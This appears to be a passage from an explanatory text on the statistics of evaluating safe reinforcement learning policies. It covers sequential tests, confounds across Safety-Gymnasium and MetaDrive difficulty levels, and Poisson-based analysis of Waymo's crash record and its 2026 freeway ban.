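A non-significant difference does not show that two policies are equally good. Sujit and colleagues tested for equivalence in simulation by requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within 3 percentage points of zero. Of 36 comparisons, 23 met this standard, 6 showed a relevant difference and 7 were inconclusive. A claim that a new algorithm is "as safe as" PPO needs a test of this kind, with a margin chosen beforehand.

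### Stopping a comparison early

An evaluator who repeats an ordinary significance test after every episode and stops at the first significant result will too often find a difference that doesn't exist. Sequential tests allow repeated checks by limiting the total chance of such an error across all of them.

Snyder and colleagues' 2025 test, STEP, handles yes-or-no outcomes such as survival. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials and a permitted error rate, such as 5%. STEP then calculates in advance which combinations of successes justify stopping after each trial. In the towel-folding comparison, STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials per policy with a maximum of 50, and after 23 with a maximum of 500, so the tenfold higher maximum added only four trials per policy. When two other policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of trials, STEP had not reached a decision after 100 trials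 each.

Episode length and return need a more general test. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, which works for any measure with known limits. The evaluator rescales the measure to run from 0 to 1 and starts an evidence score X at 1. After each pair of trials, N-SCORE multiplies X by

1 + ξ × (new policy's result − old policy's result),

where ξ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier pairs. The test declares the new policy better if X reaches 20. If the new policy is not better, each factor averages at most 1, so the chance that X ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%.

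Suppose ξ is 0.5 and the time limit is 1,000 steps. If the new policy lasts 900 steps and the old one 500, the pair multiplies X by 1.2. Seventeen such pairs in a row would be enough for a decision. If the new policy lasted 300 steps and the old one 800, the pair would multiply X by 0.75.

N-SCORE's error guarantee depends only on the average difference within each pair, so the method also works when both policies face the same layout, provided every pair gets a new layout. STEP's calculation assumes that the two outcomes in a pair are independent, so it is not designed for shared layouts.

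Detailed measures often allow a decision after fewer trials. On five simulated tasks, N-SCORE needed 598 trials in total when it used partial credit for unfinished tasks, while STEP needed 1,280 using only success or failure. Episode length may likewise distinguish two policies in fewer trials than survival probability, but a longer average episode does not imply a higher chance of reaching the time limit.

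Snyder and colleagues also applied N-SCORE to the returns of standard reinforcement learning algorithms. It separated PPO from an older algorithm, DDPG, after 8 episodes per policy on HalfCheetah and 267 on a pole-balancing task. SAC and TD3 both earned the maximum return in every pole-balancing episode, so the test correctly made no decision.

Each trial was a test episode, so these results rank particular trained policies. To compare the algorithms themselves, researchers would have to make each trial a new training run with its own seed. The result of each trial could be the trained policy's survival probability. Researchers could then use the same stopping rule to stop training new policies as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

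## Comparing results across difficulty levels

Many benchmarks offer the same task at several difficulty levels. Trends across these levels, such as a method appearing to help more as the task gets harder, are often unreliable because moving between levels usually changes several things at once, including how much of the task a policy attempts. The same survival probability can therefore mean quite different things at two levels.

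### What a level changes

The levels of the Circle task differ only in the number of walls, which rises from none to two to four. The walls affect reward as well as danger. At level 2, the largest circle that fits between them has a radius of 1.125 units. At the same speed, a robot on that path earns 73% as much reward per step as one on the edge of the 1.5-unit circle. A lower return at level 2 therefore doesn't necessarily mean worse driving.

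The Goal task changes more. The first three rows below come from Safety-Gymnasium, and the other two follow from them.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area in which objects appear | 2 × 2 | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 |
| Hazard zones | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Vases | 0 | 1, harmless | 10, touching one is a violation |
| Hazard zones per square unit | 0 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Forbidden objects per square unit | 0 | 0.89 | 1.25 |

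Level 2 has more hazard zones than level 1, but they are farther apart. Level 2 is more crowded only because touching a vase now counts as a violation. Targets are about a third farther apart at level 2, and some are out of sensor range. The robot can sense targets up to 3 units away, while the diagonal of the area is 2.8 units at level 0 and 5.7 at level 2.

The amount of driving also changes with difficulty. The car that Scherer trained with SAC had a return of 64.32 at level 1 and 4.77 at level 2. At 5 points per target, that is about 13 targets per episode at level 1 and about one at level 2. If the car's survival probability were 0.7 at both levels, it would crash about twelve times as often per target at level 2.

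Scherer trained a new policy for each level, as most studies do. A drop in survival from level 1 to level 2 can therefore come from more dangerous surroundings or from less successful training. Testing the level-1 policy at level 2 would help separate the two. The policy can run there because it receives 48 distance readings at both levels. A level-0 policy receives only 16, so it could not run at the other levels.

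### Ceilings and floors

At level 0 of both tasks, every policy survives every episode, so the results contain no information about safety. The same is true of level 0 in the FormulaOne task, where hitting a wall is not penalized and every method that Tetteh and Fleming tested scored exactly zero. Level 0 results can still show whether a method interferes with ordinary learning. In Scherer's Circle task, the cars trained with PPO and RAREID-PPO had almost the same return at level 0 (20.71 and 20.45), so the risky restarts did little harm to learning at that level.

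Survival probability can also reach its maximum at a harder level. At level 2 of the Circle task, under the original reward, the point agent's five SAC policies averaged a survival probability of 1.00, so RARE could at best tie. Both RARE versions did considerably worse. The car's SAC policies varied widely in survival at the same level, so whether a level is too easy depends on the robot and the algorithm.

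A level can also be so hard that policies barely act. Scherer found returns near zero at level 2 of the Goal task with the shaped reward. For the point agent, RAREID-SAC had the best safety figures of the three SAC methods at that level, but also the lowest return.

A floor can make the harder level look safer. Levels 1 and 2 of FormulaOne both have 200 barriers, but more of them are near the checkpoints in level 2. Tetteh and Fleming trained three constrained algorithms at both levels, with three seeds each.

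| Algorithm | Mean cost, level 1 | Mean cost, level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 45.1 | 27.6 |
| CUP | 46.9 | 33.0 |
| P3O | 133.0 | 58.7 |

Reaching a checkpoint is worth 10 points, and average returns were below 0.4 at both levels, so the cars almost never reached one. Moving barriers toward the checkpoints may have left fewer barriers where the cars were driving.

### Differences and ratios

Even when survival probabilities are not at 0 or 1, the choice of scale can reverse a conclusion about where a method helps more. Suppose a method raises survival probability from 0.90 to 0.95 at an easy level and from 0.45 to 0.60 at a hard one. The absolute gain is larger at the hard level (0.15 versus 0.05), but the relative reduction in failure probability is larger at the easy level (50% versus about 27%).

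| Scale | Easy level | Hard level | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in survival | 5 points | 15 points | Hard |
| New crash probability / old | 0.05/0.10 = 0.50 | 0.40/0.55 = 0.73 | Easy |
| New cumulative hazard / old | 0.051/0.105 = 0.49 | 0.511/0.799 = 0.64 | Easy |

The cumulative hazard is −ln S(H). S(H) is the product of (1 − hazard) over all steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and when the hazards are small, −ln S(H) is approximately the sum of the hazards. The cumulative hazard is roughly the expected number of crashes if the run continued after each crash at the same risk.

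Halving the hazard at every step halves the cumulative hazard at any difficulty level, but the gain in survival probability depends on its initial value. Survival would rise from 0.90 to 0.95 at an easy level (5 percentage points), from 0.45 to 0.67 at a harder one (22 points) and from 0.01 to 0.10 at an extreme one (9 points). The largest possible gain is 25 points, from 0.25 to 0.50. A method can therefore seem to help most at medium difficulty even when it reduces the hazard by the same proportion at every level.

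The gain in percentage points also depends on the time limit. If the hazard is constant and episodes are ten times as long, the same method raises survival from 0.35 to 0.60 at the easy level and from 0.0003 to 0.006 at the hard one. The easy level now has the larger gain, 25 points against less than 1, but the cumulative hazard ratios are still 0.49 and 0.64.

The difference in percentage points is the right scale for an operator who wants to know how many crashes a method will prevent. Over 1,000 runs of the tested length, the method prevents 50 crashes at the easy level and 150 at the hard one. The cumulative hazard ratio is better for checking whether the method reduces risk by the same proportion at both levels, or for predicting results at another run length. The ratio of crash probabilities is less suitable because it approaches 1 when runs are so long that almost all of them crash.

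Ratios are imprecise when there are few crashes. With 100 test episodes per policy, the easy-level comparison is between 10 crashes and 5, and the 95% interval for the cumulative hazard ratio is roughly 0.17 to 1.4, compared with 0.42 to 0.97 at the hard level. The improvement would then be statistically significant only at the hard level, even though the estimated ratio is better at the easy level. Papers should report the survival probabilities so that readers can compare policies on either scale.

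### Averaging over levels

The average survival probability across the two levels rises from 0.675 to 0.775, a gain of 10 percentage points, although neither level had a gain of that size. Adding a level without obstacles, where survival is always 1, would lower the average gain to 6.7 percentage points even though neither method had changed.

The headline figures for Tomashevskiy's safety filter for simulated driving are averages over four levels of changing traffic. In the merging task, the average collision rate fell by 89%, but results differ greatly between levels.

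| Traffic changes | Collision rate without filter | With filter | Difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.05% | 10.0 points | 99.5% |
| Mild | 12.3% | 0.8% | 11.5 points | 93% |
| Average | 19.9% | 1.9% | 18.0 points | 90% |
| High | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.6 points | 22% |

From no changes to average changes, the filter's reduction in collision rate grows in percentage points but shrinks as a percentage, so a reader could argue either that the filter becomes more useful or that it becomes less effective. At the highest level of change, both measures are close to zero. The unfiltered policy had its lowest collision rate at that level, so the level with the most change was not the most dangerous. The reported standard deviation of that collision rate is 8.3 points, far larger than the difference between the filtered and unfiltered policies, so there is no good evidence that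 the filter helped at that level.

The ranking of tasks also depends on whether reductions are measured in points or as percentages. Of the four driving tasks, merging had the largest average drop in points but only the third-largest percentage reduction, behind racetrack (96%) and highway (94%).

### The MetaDrive results

Tetteh and Fleming's study of CLIP shows how hard it is to interpret a trend across difficulty levels. They compared PPO-Lagrangian with a version that adds a reward bonus for images that CLIP matches to descriptions of good driving. They ran both methods in the MetaDrive simulator at three difficulty levels. Collisions did not end an episode. The cost budget was 25, and the main measure was the share of test episodes with a cost above 100, four times the budget. They tested each trained policy for 50 episodes.

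| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Road blocks in the map | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Training seeds per method | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Share over 100, PPO-Lagrangian | 14.0% | 26.0% | 31.6% |
| Share over 100, with CLIP | 32.7% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
| Change in points | +18.7 | +2.0 | −12.2 |
| 95% interval for the change | +5.3 to +35.3 | −8.8 to +14.0 | −21.8 to −3.2 |

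The CLIP bonus seems harmful in light traffic on smaller maps and helpful in dense traffic on larger ones. The choice of measurement scale cannot explain this reversal, because an increase in bad episodes is an increase on any scale. Traffic density and map size rose together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A larger map may also give the car more opportunities to collide.

The result on Hard is the best supported, because the CLIP version had fewer episodes over 100 in nine of ten matched seeds. On Easy, the baseline did better in all three seeds, but three seeds are too few for an exact test to reach the usual 5% level, and one CLIP policy with a rate of 50% accounts for much of the gap.

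Showing that the method works better on Hard than on Medium requires comparing the two changes directly, not just finding that one is significant and the other is not. The changes differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 29 if the reported intervals are treated as roughly normal, so the difference could be due to chance. The changes on Easy and Hard differ by 30.9 points, with an interval of about 13 to 49, although the Easy result again depends on three seeds.

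Tetteh and Fleming also had a second set of CLIP runs with the same effective settings and five seeds per level. Its rates differed from the main set's by 7.5 points on Easy, 6.8 on Medium and 8.2 on Hard. On the four Hard seeds that both sets used, the difference was 11.5 points, nearly as large as the reported improvement. The table compares each set with the same baseline and also includes an earlier evaluation that used different policies, fewer episodes and random traffic.

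| CLIP version minus baseline, in points | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | +18.7 | +2.0 | −12.2 |
| Second set of runs | +11.2 | −4.8 | −4.0 |
| Earlier evaluation | +5.0 | −15.0 | −1.6 |

The CLIP version did worse on Easy and better on Hard in all three rows, but its relative performance improved steadily from Easy to Hard only in the main runs. In the earlier evaluation, nearly all the benefit was on Medium.

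Tetteh and Fleming also tried two other sets of descriptions, for which the share over 100 was 26.0% and 23.3% on Easy, and 22.2% and 20.4% on Hard. The direction of the effect therefore did not depend on the exact wording. But these comparisons used the same baseline policies as the main runs, so three unusually good baseline policies on Easy would make every CLIP version look harmful there.

Part of the improvement on Hard may also come from inactivity. The inactive episodes mentioned earlier, which were much more common with CLIP, came mostly from two training seeds. The improvement in average return on Hard, from −653 to −468, does not rule out inactivity. Return and cost had a correlation of −0.995 across policies, so a car that avoided costs by staying still would also have had a better return.

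### Changing only the number of hazards

Tetteh and Fleming studied high-cost episodes and found that no tested method brought the worst navigation episodes within budget. They also ran an experiment that varied only the number of hazard zones, training OQ-SAC for the point agent at level 1 of the Goal task with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 zones. The training seed, the budget of 25 and the weight on cost stayed the same. They tested each policy for 100 episodes and calculated CVaR as the mean cost of the worst ten.

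| Hazard zones | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

The policies for 1, 4 and 8 zones give the clearest comparison because their returns are almost equal, which suggests they did similar amounts of the task. Among them, the share of episodes within budget fell from 90% to 34%, and CVaR more than quadrupled.

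With 16 zones, the share of episodes within budget rose again to 63%, which makes the most crowded map look safer than the one with 8 zones by that measure, but return fell sharply and the worst episodes went much further over budget. Episodes over budget earned about twice as much return as those within it (10.0 against 4.9), whereas with 8 zones the two groups earned about the same (26.3 against 27.7). This suggests that many episodes with 16 zones stayed within budget because the robot did little.

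The 2-zone policy did not learn the task at all, although its map was easier than the 4-zone map. It had the highest share of episodes within budget, but the six episodes over budget must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce a CVaR of 116.2. An unlucky training run is the most likely explanation for the failure to learn. Each row is a single run, so luck could also have affected any of the other results, and Tetteh and Fleming do not claim a systematic effect.

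### A better design

A study of difficulty should change one factor, keep exposure the same and repeat training at every setting. In the Goal task, an experimenter could fix the area at 4 × 4, leave out the vases and use 4, 8 and 16 hazard zones. The code for level 1 in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* sets the area and the number of hazard zones separately, so this needs only a small change. A short pilot can identify settings where policies attempt the task and some but not all of them crash.

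To keep exposure the same, each test run could end at the tenth target, a crash or a generous time limit. A policy that stands still would then count as a timeout rather than a success. The next table shows hypothetical results for two invented methods that never time out.

| Hazard zones | Crashes per 100 targets, A | Crashes per 100 targets, B | Ten targets without a crash, A | Ten targets without a crash, B |
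|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

B has 40% fewer crashes per target at every setting, but its advantage in completed runs grows from about 4 to 12 percentage points. Plotting crashes per target against the number of hazard zones, with a logarithmic vertical axis, would give two parallel lines. If B's percentage reduction in crashes per target grew with difficulty, the lines would move apart. The plot should include a point for each training seed, because an average line would hide a failed run like the one with 2 hazard zones.

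The experimenter also has to decide whether to retrain at each setting. Retraining shows whether an algorithm can learn a safe policy at that setting, while testing the same frozen policies at every setting shows how well they cope with more hazards than they trained on. Testing frozen policies also takes less compute, and differences between seeds largely cancel out because every setting uses the same policies.

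MetaDrive's Easy level has light traffic on a small map, and its Hard level has dense traffic on a large one. Adding dense traffic on the small map and light traffic on the large map, with ten seeds in each of the four cases, would show whether the effect of the CLIP bonus depends on traffic, map size or both. Because a larger map can mean a longer drive, collisions per kilometer would be a fairer measure than collisions per episode.

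## Crash rates of policies in real use

A policy that works outside a simulator usually has no time limit, and nobody regularly resets it to a starting position. Without episodes, operators cannot report a survival probability or mean episode length, so they divide crashes by exposure, such as miles for cars and operating hours or completed tasks for robots. They calculate this rate the same way regardless of how the system was built.

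### The Poisson calculation

If crashes happen independently at an average rate of λ per mile, the number of crashes in m miles follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = e^(−λm) × (λm)^k / k!

The crash rate can differ between roads. As long as the fleet keeps the same mix of roads, λ is the average rate for that mix. The model fails when crashes come in clusters, for example when one software fault sends several cars into the same obstacle. The real uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives.

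Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet with exactly that rate drives m miles without a death with probability e^(−λm). Setting this to 5%, as for test episodes without a crash, gives

λm = ln 20 = 3.00, so m = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles.

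If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate trial and use the binomial distribution, which gives the same answer as a Poisson model at such low rates. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

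The required distance grows if the test permits some deaths, and the evaluator has to fix that number in advance.

| Deaths permitted | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A fleet much safer than human drivers can still fail the zero-death test of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a fifth of the human rate has a 55% chance.

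Estimating a fleet's death rate takes far more driving than putting an upper bound on it. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that.

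The website Driverless Future objects that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the result from 275 million miles to 291 million. The objection is correct for a Poisson model, because two deaths in one crash are not independent events, but it changes the result by only 6%.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's latest safety data cover 271.3 million miles that its robotaxis drove without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The robotaxis had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes that were another driver's fault.

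| Severity | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Each crash is graded by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car. The most severe grade includes both serious injuries and deaths, because otherwise a car whose crashes were all fatal would be counted as having no serious-injury crashes.

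These rates imply about 183 injury crashes and about 3 with a serious injury or death. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the Poisson model gives 95% intervals of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

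### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers construct the benchmark in four steps:

1. They count the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They divide this count by the miles that people drove in passenger vehicles on the same types of road.
3. They raise the injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. They leave the airbag and serious-injury rates unadjusted.
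4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles because a fleet's record also counts them. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds one to Waymo's. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. With 1.9 as the benchmark, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem to crash over 70% more often than they do.

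The geographic weighting can also make a large difference. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each, so their average is 4. If 80% of a robotaxi fleet's miles are downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 crashes per million miles.

The correction for unreported injuries matters less. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74%.

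### Objections to the comparison

A common criticism, which Quartz (2026) attributes to analysts, is that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. The benchmark accounts for location but not for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so this omission would make Waymo look worse if its cars do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do.

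The average human driver is also a low standard in some respects, since the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Vehicle age seems to explain little of the gap between Waymo's cars and human-driven ones. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of all ages and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021.

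Differences in reporting make it harder to compare driverless cars with human drivers. Companies with driverless cars must report crashes to the federal government, and until June 2025 this included even the slightest contact. Human drivers often don't report crashes that cause substantial damage. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard.

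*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, based on 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. The comparison relies on subjective judgments, but they come from researchers outside Waymo and do not depend on an estimate of how many human crashes go unreported. Because the sample is small, random variation alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 75% for the reduction.

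The results also varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and the benchmark probably also contributes to the gap. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, without giving more weight to the dense streets where its cars do much of their driving.

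Neither method works for companies that keep their mileage secret. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, which requires no mileage data but cannot show who crashes more often. For example, rear-end crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and only 17% of those in the human benchmark, but Waymo has 48% fewer of them per mile than the benchmark. Their share is high because Waymo's rate of other injury crashes is even further below the benchmark.

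### The November 2026 freeway case

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones.

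Waymo stated that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not add to a crash count. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets but kept its service on city streets.

The ban is consistent with the 82% reduction, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Even a freeway crash rate of zero would not have shown that entering closures was safe, because a car that enters one may meet workers on foot or parked machinery, and whether it hits anything depends partly on luck. If a fleet entered 15 closures without a collision, the probability of a collision per entry could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

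A better measure here is the share of encountered closures that the cars enter. Potter notes that Waymo had already described more than a dozen incursions in a federal recall report in June. That count does not give a failure rate without the number of closures the cars handled correctly. It does show a recurring fault, and since Waymo had made changes after a similar pause in May, the November incidents are evidence that those changes were not enough.

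Other failures may also have little effect on crash statistics. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* mentions trouble during a blackout in San Francisco, on flooded roads and around school buses. An operator can track such events by listing traffic rules and hazards in advance, then recording how often the cars encounter each one and how often they respond wrongly.

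### Robots that work or learn for long periods

A fall is the obvious equivalent of a crash for a walking robot, while for a robot arm it may be a dropped object or a collision with a shelf. Exposure should include only the time the robot spends working, because counting hours spent charging or waiting for repairs would make the robot look more reliable than it is.

Crash counts leave out falls that people prevent, for example by catching the robot or pressing the stop button just in time. Suppose a robot works for 200 hours with 2 falls and 18 interventions. It averages 100 hours between falls, but only 10 hours between events of either kind. If simulations suggest that 6 of the interventions prevented a fall, the best estimate without human help is 200/8 = 25 hours between falls. Kalra and Paddock describe developers of self-driving cars doing a similar analysis after a safety driver takes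 over.

Intervention rates also depend on the supervisor. A nervous supervisor may stop the robot twice as often as a relaxed one, so growing trust in the robot can lower the rate by itself. An operator should write down the conditions for intervening before the test and report falls and interventions separately.

Success rates from short tests can look much less impressive when converted to time between failures. In the towel-folding tests by Snyder and colleagues (2025), the better of the two checkpoints succeeded in 92% of 50 trials, or one failure per 12.5 towels. Because there were only four failures, the 95% interval is wide, from about 5 to 45 towels per failure. At one towel every two minutes, a robot with the measured failure rate would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift.

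Records of robots that learn on real hardware are often short too. The race car that Wendl and colleagues (2026) trained stayed within its safety constraint in all five repetitions, but five successes alone cannot rule out a 45% chance that another repetition would violate the constraint.

Time or distance between failures is easy to understand but awkward for comparisons. In an example from Waymo, one driving system improves from 750,000 to a million miles between crashes, and another from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first system's crash rate falls by 25% and the second's by 50%. Crashes per mile or failures per hour show this difference directly.

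A robot that works for months is also less likely to have a constant failure rate, because its joints and sensors wear out. Its curve of cumulative failures against operating hours would steepen over time.

### What software updates do to the count

Like a crash total from training, a fleet's cumulative crash count combines crashes from different versions of the policy. Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes in 100 million miles, then installs an update and has 30 in the next 10 million. Its cumulative rate is about 1.2 crashes per million miles, although the current software crashes 3 times per million. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its record.

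Waymo pools crash data from all its software releases and argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes for statistical tests. This argument holds for severe crashes. At Waymo's average rate, an update that drives 20 million miles would average about 0.2 crashes with a serious injury or death. Even if the update tripled the risk, it would have a 52% chance of having none.

The constraint is much weaker for injury crashes. The same 20 million miles would produce about 13 of them at the average rate. If an update doubled that rate, a one-sided test at the 5% level would have about a 90% chance of detecting the increase. An operator could therefore report injury crashes by release, or over a recent window of miles, and pool releases only for the most severe crashes.

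Waymo's older results give some reassurance about its average performance over time. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a study of the first 7.1 million driverless miles, which found a rate of injury crashes 80% lower than that of human drivers. Those miles are less than 3% of the current total, so the 82% reduction comes almost entirely from later driving. The later releases evidently did about as well against human drivers on average, though the cities and the benchmark also changed. These averages are weak evidence about any single release, including the one now on the road.

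Changes in reporting rules can also distort a trend. Once companies no longer had to report the slightest contact, the number of reports per mile could have fallen even if the cars drove no better. Injury crashes remained reportable, so comparing their rates before and after the change is more reliable.

Miles driven by old software are still relevant if the update changed little, but how relevant is a matter of judgment. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that analysts should use road mileage to add to the confidence they had before the cars started driving. Suppose engineering tests make an analyst 90% sure that a car's death rate is half the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, with a 10% chance that it is double. After 100 million miles without a death, the probabilities of that record are 0.58 and 0.11 respectively, and the analyst's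 confidence rises to

0.9 × 0.58 / (0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.11) = 98%.

The calculation assumes that the software stayed the same throughout. After a major update, the analyst would have to return to a figure closer to 90%, or lower if the engineering tests did not cover the new version. Waymo likewise uses tests before each release, not its crash record, to decide whether new software is safe enough to use.
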